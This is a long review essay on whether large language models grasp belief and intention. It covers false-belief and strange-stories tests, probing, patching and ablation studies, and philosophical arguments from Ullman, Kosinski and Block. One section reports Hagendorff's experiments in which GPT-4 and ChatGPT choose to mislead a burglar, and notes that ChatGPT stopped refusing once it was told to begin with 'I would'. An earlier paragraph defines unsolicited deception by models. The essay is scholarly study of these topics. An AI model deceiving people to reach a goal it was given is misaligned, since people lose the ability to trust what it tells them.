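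Researchers who study deception by the models themselves often avoid the word "trying". *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception? (2025)* counts a model's output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, and if someone believing it would help the model follow its instructions. This makes deception easier to measure because researchers don't have to decide whether a model has intentions. Read literally, though, the definition leaves out double bluffs, in which a speaker tells the truth expecting to be disbelieved.

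### The Strange Stories

De Haan and colleagues gave newer models the strange stories that van Duijn and colleagues had used with schoolchildren. The models had to explain why a character says something in stories that involve lies, pretending, jokes, white lies, misunderstandings, sarcasm and double bluffs.

GPT-5, R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, with thinking on or off, all got full marks on the first five types of story. GPT-5 also got full marks on the other two, sarcasm and double bluffs. On sarcasm, Claude with thinking and Grok-3-mini each scored 0.83 out of 1. On double bluffs, R1 and Claude with thinking scored 0.83, and Claude without thinking scored 0.67. If there were three stories of each type, a score of 0.83 would mean losing half the credit for one story. With thinking on, Claude did slightly worse on sarcasm and slightly better on double bluffs, so thinking made no overall difference.

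In the sarcasm story that Claude and Grok-3-mini misread, a father asks his son to clean the kitchen. The son decides to clean inside the cabinets too, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts everywhere. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but decided that the father had seen only the clean part of the room, which would make his remark an honest mistake. They based their interpretation of the remark on what they thought he had seen, so the error seems to be about perception. They made a similar error about the flower that Adu would see when he came home.

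In the double-bluff story, a hide-and-seek player described as very smart wants to avoid being found immediately and can hide in a shed or behind a tree. The shed conceals more but is the obvious place to look, and the player chooses it anyway. The intended explanation is that the player expects the seeker to skip the obvious place. The models that lost marks considered this but decided that the player chose the shed for its better concealment. De Haan and colleagues admit that this answer makes some sense, so the lost marks may reflect an ambiguous story as much as a failure to understand bluffing.

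The near-perfect scores are weak evidence for a similar reason. Psychologists have used the strange stories since 1994, and each type has a typical plot that suggests the answer. In one, the girl gets books instead of a rabbit and says she is happy. To find out whether a model considers what she wants, a tester could add that she changed her mind that morning and now preferred books. She would then be telling the truth, and a model that still called her answer a white lie would be relying on the typical plot. Writing a new story with the same plot, as van Duijn and colleagues did, doesn't test whether a model does this. De Haan and colleagues say that they can't rule out such learned associations for all of their tests.

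### Choosing a deceptive act

Understanding a lie in a story is different from choosing to tell one. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on tasks in which the best choice was to mislead someone. In one, the model is in a house with a burglar who wants to steal an expensive item. Only the model knows which room the item is in, and the prompt says that the model wants to prevent the theft. The burglar asks where the item is, and the model has to point to one of two rooms. In another task, the model has to put a misleading label on one of two boxes.

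GPT-4 chose the deceptive option 98% of the time with the rooms and 100% of the time with the boxes. ChatGPT did so 90% and 98% of the time. It often refused to answer the question about the rooms, saying it wouldn't assist in illegal activities, until Hagendorff told it to begin with "I would". Averaged over all the deception tasks, davinci-003 chose the deceptive option 63% of the time, and GPT-2 XL chose it 50% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

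Hagendorff wrote the tasks by hand, to keep them out of the training data, and used GPT-4 to produce 120 versions of each. He also gave the models matching false-belief tasks, in which someone looks for the item after getting bad advice. Models that did better on these tended to deceive more successfully, with correlations of 0.61 for the rooms and 0.67 for the boxes. He warns that these figures are uncertain because he tested only ten models. Better language skill could also explain the correlations, as it could Kosinski's.

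A model can pass the simple version of the burglar task by always sending the burglar to the room with the cheap object, without considering what he will believe. That rule fails in Hagendorff's harder version, a double bluff. A friend tells the model that the burglar expects to be tricked, so the model has to point to the room where the valuable object really is. Hagendorff reports that asking models to reason step by step improved their performance in complex scenarios of this kind.

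*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)* criticises what others have concluded from these results. It argues that the prompt states who knows what, so the model doesn't have to infer a hidden mental state. The prompt also supplies a goal that only deception can achieve, so a deceptive answer shows that the model can choose a suitable means, but not that it wishes to deceive. The criticism is fair, though the model may still have to work out how pointing to a room will change the burglar's beliefs. It also leaves open whether models would score as well on slightly altered stories. One useful change would be to let the burglar see the item through a glass door before he asks. Pointing to the other room could then no longer fool him, and a model that expected it to work would be making the same mistake davinci-003 made about the transparent bag.

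## Evidence from inside the models

A new story, such as one in which the burglar looks through a glass door, can expose one shortcut, but some other rule will usually fit the new answers too. Answers alone therefore can't show whether a model represents what the burglar believes, so some researchers have examined how models calculate their answers.

### Probing and intervention

In probing, researchers record some of the numbers that a model's layers compute as it reads hundreds of stories. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about each story from these numbers, such as whether a character believes that a jug contains oat milk. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If it also works on stories it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about what the character believes.

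The model may not use the information a probe detects. A probe could probably detect from the same numbers whether a story uses British spelling, which has no bearing on the answer. A complicated probe might also compute the character's belief itself from simpler facts about the story, so researchers usually prefer simple probes.

In an intervention, researchers change the numbers partway through a model's calculation to see whether its answer changes. They can push the numbers in a chosen direction or replace them with numbers from another story, which is a method called patching. If the answer changes as predicted, the numbers affect it. Raimondi and colleagues used a form of patching to study the side-effect effect.

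### Decoding what Noor believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story from the BigToM test, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one ending and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk and trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

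| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The jug contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | The jug contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | The jug contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | The jug contains oat milk | no | yes |

This design rules out two simple explanations. A probe that detected only whether the statement was true, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would be right about her belief half the time. To do better, it needs numbers that combine both facts.

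The researchers took these numbers from the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many individual heads could predict whether the statement was true, with accuracy up to 97.8%. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with accuracy up to 78.3%. Probes that predicted both facts at once reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of about a thousand heads, but they are far above chance.

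When asked directly what characters believed, Mistral got 95% of the true-belief stories right but only 33% of the false-belief ones. On the false-belief stories, the best probe for the character's belief was right 76% of the time. Mistral therefore seems to have had information about false beliefs that it mostly failed to use. This is why decoding alone cannot show how a model reaches its answers.

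### Changing the answers

Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in several directions while the model was answering. One direction, derived from the probes for both facts, pointed towards "the character believes this, but it is false". The last column of the table gives the share of scenarios in which a model got both versions right.

| Model and intervention | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions |
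|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come from just any disturbance to the model. The direction for the character's belief alone also had almost no effect, even though a probe could read that belief from the same heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger signal about the facts masked the belief signal.

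The successful direction may partly have made Mistral more likely to answer that people are mistaken, whatever the story. If that were its only effect, a fall in the true-belief score from 95% to 85% would have come with a rise in the false-belief score to about 57%, calculated with d′, the measure used above for o3-mini. The false-belief score rose to 66%, so Mistral probably got somewhat better at telling the two kinds of story apart, but a shift in bias could explain much of the gain. The real improvement may be a little larger, because some of the lost true-belief answers were only in the wrong format.

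DeepSeek's results are less encouraging. The share of scenarios in which it got both versions right rose by only one percentage point, while the share in which it got both wrong fell from 17% to 1%.

In some of its original mistakes, Mistral described the character's belief correctly but chose the wrong letter. In one story, a cat crushes the tomatoes that Juan has bought for a salsa, and he doesn't notice. Mistral chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" but wrote beside it that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe. It made the same mistake in stories about a projector and a school of fish. The intervention corrected all three, so part of its effect was to help the model match its answer to the right letter.

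The effect carried over to some other tests. The direction found with questions about belief raised Mistral's score from 30% to 40% on predicting what a mistaken character would do. It also raised the score from 63.8% to 71.0% on the false-belief questions in ToMi, whose stories look quite different. Scores on general knowledge and grammar hardly changed.

Unlike Ullman's stories, each of these states whether the character noticed the change. A useful next step would be to train a probe on stories like Noor's and apply it to Sam's transparent bag. If the probe indicated "popcorn" while the model answered "chocolate", the model would have represented Sam's belief without using it in its answer. If the probe also indicated "chocolate", the error would probably have come earlier, when the model processed what Sam could see.

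### How a model looks up an answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps between a story and an answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt tells the model that people have beliefs only about what they did or observed, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. According to the researchers, the model finds the answer as follows:

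1. It labels each item by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. The researchers call these labels ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, together with the label "second drink". This binds the person, the container and the drink together.
3. When it reaches the question, it brings the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. An attention head finds the matching copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
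4. Another attention head uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and copies it as the answer.

The third and fourth steps are "lookbacks", in which the model uses a label to retrieve information it stored earlier. To match labels, an attention head multiplies a list of numbers at the current token with a list at each earlier token, pair by pair, and adds up the products. The higher the total for an earlier token, the more the head copies from it.

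The best evidence for this account comes from patching the final token. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the numbers for the final token from this story into the original one. If those numbers had already contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, it instead answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. The numbers at those layers must therefore have represented "first drink". After layer 56, the same patch made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases.

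To test the second step, the researchers replaced the numbers at the two drinks with those from a story in which the same two sentences came in the opposite order. Doing this around layers 33 to 38 made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee", as expected if the labels linking each drink to a person are stored there. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results.

### When one character can see another

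In other versions, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains from "unknown" to "coffee". Llama-3-70B answered about 92% of such questions correctly.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another label, the visibility ID, at the sentence about who can see whom. Later tokens use it to retrieve information about Carla, probably her ordering ID, which lets the model attribute her knowledge to Bob. They copied the model's internal numbers from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not, to find where this would change the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

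| Tokens patched | Layers where the patch changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | about 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone. The researchers explain that each patch replaced only one of two matching labels, so the model could not connect them.

Prakash and colleagues consider this strong evidence of a systematic solution rather than superficial statistical association. They showed that the model does more than match whole stories to answers, but the solution they found is narrow. Each container in the main stories is filled only once, so a character may not know what is in it but is never mistaken about it. The model could use the first set of lookbacks to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" equally well. A model could also use such lookbacks to follow the rule that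 seemed to fit GPT-4's answers to altered stories, that a character's beliefs match whatever he last did, saw happen or heard about.

The researchers did not try Ullman's alterations. Their stories use opaque containers and state outright who can observe whom, much as Pi and colleagues' easiest version states that Anna recognises what is inside. They found signs of the same steps, in similar layers, with BigToM's true-belief and false-belief stories. But the model encoded the labels in different directions there, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. With three characters and three containers, the models still succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none reliably solved the versions with visibility sentences.

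All the patching experiments used stories the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its failures. Researchers could investigate these failures by making Carla's cup transparent and having Bob look at it, without saying that he can observe her. If no visibility ID appeared, the model would have failed to infer what Bob can see. If one appeared and the answer was still "unknown", the problem would be in a later step.

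### Damaging a small set of parameters

Another approach is to alter the model's parameters, which stay the same from story to story. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the parameters that matter most for theory-of-mind tasks. They estimated how much changing each parameter would affect a model's error on these tasks, then selected the most sensitive ones, excluding any that also mattered for ordinary text. They replaced the selected parameters with an average value. In some models this meant changing as little as 0.001% of all parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

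The study used Kosinski's final set of stories, which includes true-belief controls, so its results include some altered versions. In the "informed" controls, someone tells the character the truth. The average covers all eight kinds of story.

| Model, before → after | False belief, contents | Informed, contents | False belief, transfer | Informed, transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% → 32% | 94.5% → 81.5% | 48% → 20% | 73% → 50.5% | 61.7% → 49.0% |
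| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5% → 96% | 89.5% → 66.5% | 68% → 64% | 47% → 23% | 60.8% → 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5% → 54.5% | 77% → 40% | 10.5% → 13% | 47.5% → 39.5% | 38.3% → 38.1% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74% → 73% | 93% → 90% | 60.5% → 62.5% | 77.5% → 78.5% | 61.8% → 63.4% |

The averages fell in every model except Jamba, but the details do not look like the loss of a single ability. Llama-3-8B got much worse at false beliefs. Its instruction-tuned version got better at false beliefs about contents but much worse on stories in which someone had told the character the truth. It also fell from 41% to 17% on stories in which the character opens the container and looks inside, the closest of Kosinski's controls to Ullman's transparent bag. The damage seems to have made the instruction-tuned version more likely to treat characters as mistaken. Wu and colleagues tried many settings for each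 model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, which exaggerates the effect.

The damaged models also got worse at repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary position encoding, which many models, though not Jamba, use to keep track of where words are in a text. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, told the Stevens Institute of Technology that models use patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words to form internal "beliefs". A simpler conclusion is that a model needs to know where words are to follow any story, whether or not it is about beliefs. These parameters would then meet an auxiliary demand of the test, as eyesight does for a human reader.

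### Whether the mechanism is specific to belief

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared beliefs with other cases where a text describes something that differs from the facts. They gave three small open models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions replaced the painting with a dream, a film, the past, or what someone believes. They then looked for a small set of directions in the model's internal numbers that controlled which colour it named. Directions found with one kind of context also worked for the others, including belief, far better than random directions did.

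This suggests that models track beliefs with the same mechanism they use for paintings and stories within stories. That would be an efficient way to store a belief, and people may do something similar. But these sentences state what the person believes, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what she can see. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a companion paper, concludes that the model separates belief from reality when it selects a value for the answer, because the stored value has no label marking which of the two it belongs to. According to Steele and colleagues, this selection and the lookbacks found by Prakash's team are two stages of one mechanism.

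Interventions also have limits. Steele and colleagues cite a proof that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mathematical translation between the two. They therefore allow only simple translations and check that the directions work on contexts they were not trained on. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from Heimersheim and Nanda that patching shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up but does not fully explain the model's method. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that results depend on how researchers choose the replacement story and measure the answer. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses certain information in one set of stories, but only further experiments can show whether it does so in altered ones.

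*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) adds a check for shortcuts to this kind of research. It applies patching to two recent open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and sorts questions about nested beliefs by whether a shortcut would work. For example, if the question is where Anna thinks Ben thinks the key is, and Anna is right about Ben, a model can answer correctly by considering only what Ben thinks. The paper also blocks each model from using one paragraph at a time as it answers, to see which paragraphs the answer depends on. The same methods would work on stories with transparent containers.

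### Little comparable work on intention

Researchers have done much less of this work on intention. Some have looked for traces of beliefs, desires and intentions in models' activity during conversations. In a related study, *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) report evidence that theory of mind is integrated in language models with pragmatic reasoning, which includes working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Raimondi and colleagues' experiment concerned ratings of intentional action but did not test whether the model represents what the agent is trying to do.

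The story of Grace and the powder would suit such a test. Researchers could train a probe to tell the intentional poisonings from the neutral acts, then apply it to the accidents and the failed attempts. A probe that had only learned to detect deaths would label the accident intentional and the failed attempt neutral.

A probe that passed could still be detecting that Grace expects her friend to fall ill, so researchers should also test it on the version with the antidote. If it passed again, they could shift the model's activations in the direction the probe had found. If that direction represents intention, the model should change its answer about what Grace was trying to do, but not its answers about what she believed or what happened to her friend.

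## The arguments about whether models have the concept

Without experiments of this kind, people have to judge what models understand mainly from their answers. Most of the argument is about whether models have the concept of belief. A person who has this concept can work out what others believe, and what they are likely to do as a result, in situations she has never met before. Sceptics cite models' failures on altered stories, and their opponents cite the successes on standard ones.

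### The argument from failure

The sceptics' argument has three premises:

- Anyone who has the concept of belief will answer the altered story correctly, unless something else gets in the way.
- The model answers it incorrectly.
- Nothing else got in the way.

If all three are true, the model lacks the concept. Ullman's own conclusion is more cautious. He says theory of mind has "probably not" emerged in language models and considers its absence the simplest explanation of their mistakes.

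Ullman argues that an outlying failure can outweigh a high average, so a few failures by davinci-003 can matter even though it solved 93% of Kosinski's original tasks. He gives the analogy of a machine that correctly answers 100 problems such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is 99%, but it has probably memorised a table of answers, because a general method of multiplying would also work for larger numbers.

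Suppose that someone who can multiply gets 213 × 261 wrong one time in 20, and a machine with a memorised table always gets it wrong. Both get easy problems right, so even 100 correct answers to those don't help us decide which we are testing. But the machine is 20 times as likely as the person to get 213 × 261 wrong, so a wrong answer there is evidence that we are testing the machine. In the same way, a model could answer the standard Sally-Anne story correctly because it understands beliefs or because it has learned the usual plot. We can use the altered story to tell which.

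The premise that the model fails is true only of some models. Davinci-003 got the first belief question wrong in all eight of Ullman's altered stories, but the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested mostly failed only the stories with transparent containers or with "on" in place of "in". Ullman expected such progress. He says that by the time someone shows that one system lacks an ability, someone else is claiming it for a newer system. His results therefore can't support a conclusion about language models in general.

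### Whether people's mistakes weaken the argument

Strachan and colleagues found that people also tend to fail the transfer stories with transparent containers, which undermines the premise that anyone with the concept will answer correctly. If more than half of the people who understand beliefs get a story wrong, a model that lacks the concept is less than twice as likely to fail that story as a model that has it. Failure is then much weaker evidence than in the multiplication example, where the factor was 20.

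A sceptic can reply that models did worse than people overall, and that GPT-4 also failed the version in which Mia announces the move in advance, which people handled better. GPT-4's mistakes were also more consistent. It chose the wrong container in all of Shapira and colleagues' transfer stories with transparent containers. But each person in Strachan and colleagues' study read only one version of one story, so we don't know whether the people who failed would have failed others too.

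The sceptic can add that we have plenty of other evidence that people understand beliefs. Someone who misreads the story about Lucy's juice may still know to explain what happened in a meeting to colleagues who missed it. This is a good reason not to conclude that the person lacks the concept, but it doesn't make the same mistake stronger evidence that a model lacks it. The argument from failure is stronger for stories that people find easy. The popcorn stories may be easy for people, but Strachan and colleagues didn't test people on them.

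### Whether something else got in the way

A model may also fail because of an auxiliary demand of the test, such as understanding the physical scene. Ullman accepts that this may happen with the cat that sits "on" a box. Keller and Eisenmann think it explains many of the mistakes. A model trained only on language has no experience of seeing through a clear bag, so it may have more trouble inferring that Sam can see the popcorn. They cite Pi and colleagues, whose versions of the story spelled out the missing steps.

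Those results support only part of this explanation. GPT-4 improved most when the story said what Anna recognised, and a sceptic can reasonably count inferring what she recognised as part of theory of mind.

A sceptic can also point out that defending davinci-003 requires a different excuse for each mistake. The model would have to misunderstand clear plastic in one story, the word "on" in another, and a friend's advice in a third. A single explanation, that davinci-003 had learned how such stories usually go, covers all of these mistakes, which is a reason to prefer it for that model. It fits GPT-4 less well, because GPT-4 usually got the answer right when someone told the character about the move.

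### Whether grasp comes in degrees

Keller and Eisenmann object to treating thought and cognition as all-or-nothing. They say Ullman's paper makes this mistake, as does a study that took reasoning models' failures on larger logic puzzles to show that the models don't think. If a capacity were either fully present or absent, they argue, any significant gap between people and models would prove that models lack it. But people differ in how well they understand other minds. They also think critics who point to selected failures have to explain the successes, given growing evidence that models generalise beyond their training data.

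A sceptic could reply that even if understanding comes in degrees, a high score doesn't by itself show that a model has a partial grasp of belief. A child who can multiply two-digit numbers but gets lost with three-digit ones partly grasps multiplication, whereas a machine that looks up answers in a table of 100 products doesn't grasp it at all, and adding another thousand products wouldn't change that. Anyone who claims that a model partly grasps belief should be able to say which part it has.

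GPT-4 had plausibly mastered part of the concept. Its mistakes on the transfer stories suggest that it kept track of what a character had done, witnessed or heard, but not of what he would notice on returning to the room. That would be a real but limited ability to work out what people believe, which an all-or-nothing verdict or an average over all the stories would hide. It is much harder to identify a part that davinci-003 had mastered, since it still answered "chocolate" even when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn herself.

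### The argument from success

Psychologists have long treated passing the false-belief task as evidence that a child has a theory of mind. Kosinski argued that since language models now pass too, either they have a theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it and psychologists have to reconsider decades of research on children. He added that if a model can pass by using patterns in language, the researchers who designed the tests missed those patterns, and children might be using them as well.

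Ullman replied that the models he knew of did not really pass, since small changes made them fail. But he thought later models might pass both the standard stories and his variations, so he also challenged the dilemma, arguing that a test can be valid for children without being valid for machines.

The same test result can be good evidence of an ability in one test-taker and poor evidence in another. Reading the bottom line of an eye chart is good evidence of sharp sight in most patients, but not in a patient who has memorised the letters. An optician who learns that one patient has done this can keep using the chart for other patients, but she knows that this one could have recited the line without seeing it. Ullman points out that children learn from vastly less language than models do, and that we have reason to think children and models are built differently. A four-year-old who passes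 the Sally-Anne task can't have read thousands of similar stories.

Hu and colleagues make the same point with a test of self-recognition. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal, then provides a mirror. Those who touch their own forehead are counted as recognising themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect red. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

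This is enough to escape the dilemma, but it shows only that a model *could* pass without a theory of mind. Showing that a particular model did so takes further evidence. For the robot, a tester could easily get it by moving the dot to the robot's shoulder and seeing whether it still touched its forehead. Altered stories test language models in the same way, so the comparison with the robot becomes less convincing as newer models pass more of them.

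Kosinski's challenge to psychologists also has some force even if we set models aside. Researchers already disagreed about whether children pass by attributing beliefs or by assuming that someone who missed an event will get things wrong. A false-belief score without controls was never very strong evidence. Psychologists can, however, check a child's score against much else that the child does, and Pang and colleagues ask for similarly cumulative evidence before anyone attributes a theory of mind to a model.

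### Whether it matters how an answer is produced

In his reply, Ullman assumes that two systems can give the same answers even when only one of them understands. He traces this idea to the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block was responding to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. After each message from the judge, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its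 replies came from the programmers.

No one could build Block's machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Even if only 10¹⁵ of them made sense, a figure Block picks arbitrarily, a conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than, as Block holds, the nature of its processes.

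The impossibility of building Block's machine matters more when the question is about real models. A single false-belief story with blanks for two names, an object and two containers has 10¹⁵ versions if each blank has 1,000 options. A model with 70 billion parameters must store everything it has learned in those 7 × 10¹⁰ numbers, so it can't hold a separate answer for each version. It must be using something more general, which could be an understanding of belief but could also be a rule such as "name the first place". Block's machine shows that how an answer is produced can matter, but it isn't evidence of how language models produce theirs.

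Another of Block's examples fits language models better. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he plays brilliantly without understanding chess. People with a theory of mind wrote the text that models learn from, and a model might just be passing on the results of their thinking. But Block says that if a machine's designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although we owe much of it to our parents. So the question is whether a model repeats answers that people have worked out or has learned a way to work them out itself.

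Some critics think that the way developers train models settles whether they have the concept. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who says that language models stitch strings of symbols together according to how likely they are to occur together. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training objective doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. A model that learns to predict the next word might likewise learn to track beliefs because that improves its predictions. Researchers have to study the model to find out whether it has done so.

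### Matching people's answers or their computations

Hu and colleagues think that researchers often disagree because they mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. It could mean reaching the same view as a person about the mental state behind an action, or also reaching that view by the same computation. Most of the evidence in favour of models is about their answers, while researchers who report failures usually want to know how models reach them. Both sides can be right, because a model could give the same answers as a person by a different computation, just as a machine with a large enough multiplication table can give the same products as a person without multiplying.

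They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before. The first is that the model gives the same answers as people. The second is that it also uses the same computation as people, whatever that is. The third adds that this computation is a kind of theory, a model of how mental states lead to actions, which can be run backwards to infer from what someone did what she probably believed and wanted. Psychologists don't agree that people work this way. People might instead imagine themselves in the other person's place, or link visible features of behaviour directly to mental states.

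Hu and colleagues recommend studying computations, partly because of a problem they call "training away". A machine that adds the right answer to its table each time it gets a product wrong will keep scoring higher without ever learning to multiply. A company that keeps updating its model on questions it failed could create the same illusion of progress, so Hu and colleagues advise researchers to use open models that nobody is changing. Ullman had already worried that publishing altered stories would help future models pass without showing what they had learned, and he apologised in a footnote for publishing some himself.

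The AGENT benchmark has been offered as an example of a better test. A system might learn from scenes in which someone takes a bridge over a pit instead of walking around it, and then have to interpret a scene in which someone goes through a hole in a wall. The scenes differ, but in both the person takes the easier route to a goal. This comes closer to testing a grasp of intention than most belief stories do.

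However, requiring a model to match people's computation is a strict test. Block imagined Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do but whose minds process information quite differently. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent. His argument excludes only some kinds of processing, such as looking up a stored reply. A model could therefore understand beliefs in a way that people don't, and a difference in computation alone wouldn't show that it lacks the concept. The test is also hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly what computation people use. The label-matching steps that Prakash and colleagues traced inside Llama are clearly more than a table of answers, but it isn't known whether people do anything similar.

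### From belief to intention

Nearly all of this debate is about belief, but it bears on intention because we usually can't tell what someone wants or is trying to do without some idea of what she believes. Block recounts an example from the philosophers Chisholm and Geach. A man who wants an ice cream cone will take one you offer him, but not if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke.

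Suppose that half of all people want an ice cream, that those who want one accept it 90% of the time if they recognise it, and that everyone else always refuses. If a man recognises the ice cream he is offered and refuses it, the chance that he wants one falls from 50% to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If he thinks it is axle grease, he would refuse it whether or not he wanted an ice cream, so the chance stays at 50%. An observer who is wrong about what he believes will misjudge what he wants, even if the rest of her reasoning is correct.

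So if a model gets characters' beliefs wrong in a certain kind of story, we should expect it to also get wrong any intentions that depend on those beliefs. In the story of Grace's blue powder, for example, it would mistake a poisoning for an accident. Such errors are a good reason to worry about the model's judgements, but they don't show that it lacks the concept of intention.

Child development gives another reason to distinguish understanding intentions from understanding false beliefs. Infants begin to tell intentional actions from accidents roughly three years before children usually pass false-belief tasks. Ullman likewise lists attributing goals separately from attributing beliefs. If people can have some grasp of intention before they can pass these tests, failing the tests can't show that a model has none. Models learn very differently from infants, though, so they may not acquire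 the two abilities in the same order.

Correct answers about beliefs don't settle whether a model has the concept of intention either. A model could correctly answer that Grace expects the antidote to make her friend sick and still mistake this side effect for her aim. It could also identify what someone knows and then fail to use it, as GPT-5 seems to have done in many of Gu and colleagues' stories.

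### Three claims about a model's grasp of intention

People who say that a model "understands intention" may be making any of three claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers familiar cases correctly | High scores on typical stories about accidents, attacks and lies | Whether it relies on the usual plot |
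| It tracks intention across altered cases | Its answer changes when an edit changes what someone is trying to do, and otherwise stays the same | Whether it does this in the way people do |
| It has the concept that people have | It also makes distinctions and mistakes like people's, and uses similar computations | How exactly those computations have to match |

A model could track intention very well without having the human concept, as Block's Martians might. People have the concept but don't track beliefs perfectly, as their answers about transparent containers show. So a few mistakes on altered stories are strong evidence that a model doesn't track intention reliably, but weaker evidence that it lacks the concept.

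None of the three claims implies that the model has intentions of its own, because judging what Grace is trying to do is different from trying to do something oneself. A cat stalking a bird is presumably trying to catch it, whether or not the cat can think about anyone's intentions. Conversely, a model might be able to sort stories about accidents from stories about attacks without trying to achieve anything. Evidence about a model's own aims would have to come from how it acts.

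### Relying on a model's judgement

Suppose a company uses a model to decide which complaints describe deliberate harm. If the model handles only familiar cases, it could still be useful for sorting the clear ones, as long as a person deals with the rest. But it is hard to tell which cases are which. Davinci-003 assigned a 95% probability to its wrong answer to the first question about the transparent bag, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would not have caught the mistake.

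An average score can hide this problem. If 2% of 10,000 complaints are unusual, and a model judges 99% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the unusual ones correctly, its overall accuracy is 97.4%. It makes 98 mistakes on the 9,800 ordinary complaints and 160 on the 200 unusual ones, so 62% of its mistakes fall on 2% of the complaints. If the model always assumes that harm was intended, its mistakes on the unusual complaints all go against people who meant no harm. A majority vote over repeated runs would hardly help, because the model would tend to make the same mistake each time.

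The unusual cases may also be more common where the judgement matters most. People rarely go to court over an obvious accident, and someone who wants to deceive has a reason to make her act look like an innocent mistake. If unusual cases made up 30% of the total, the same model's accuracy would fall to about 75%.

A model that tracked intention across altered cases would deserve more trust, though only for the kinds of alteration that someone had tested. For this purpose, it matters little whether a failure comes from a missing concept or an auxiliary demand. A person whom the model wrongly accuses is harmed even if the model only misread the word "transparent". This is why Hu and colleagues accept the strictest tests for applications that could cause harm, even though they want tests with fewer auxiliary demands for science. The cause does matter to anyone trying to fix the problem. For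 example, models' judgements improved greatly when Gu and colleagues reminded them to consider what each person knew.

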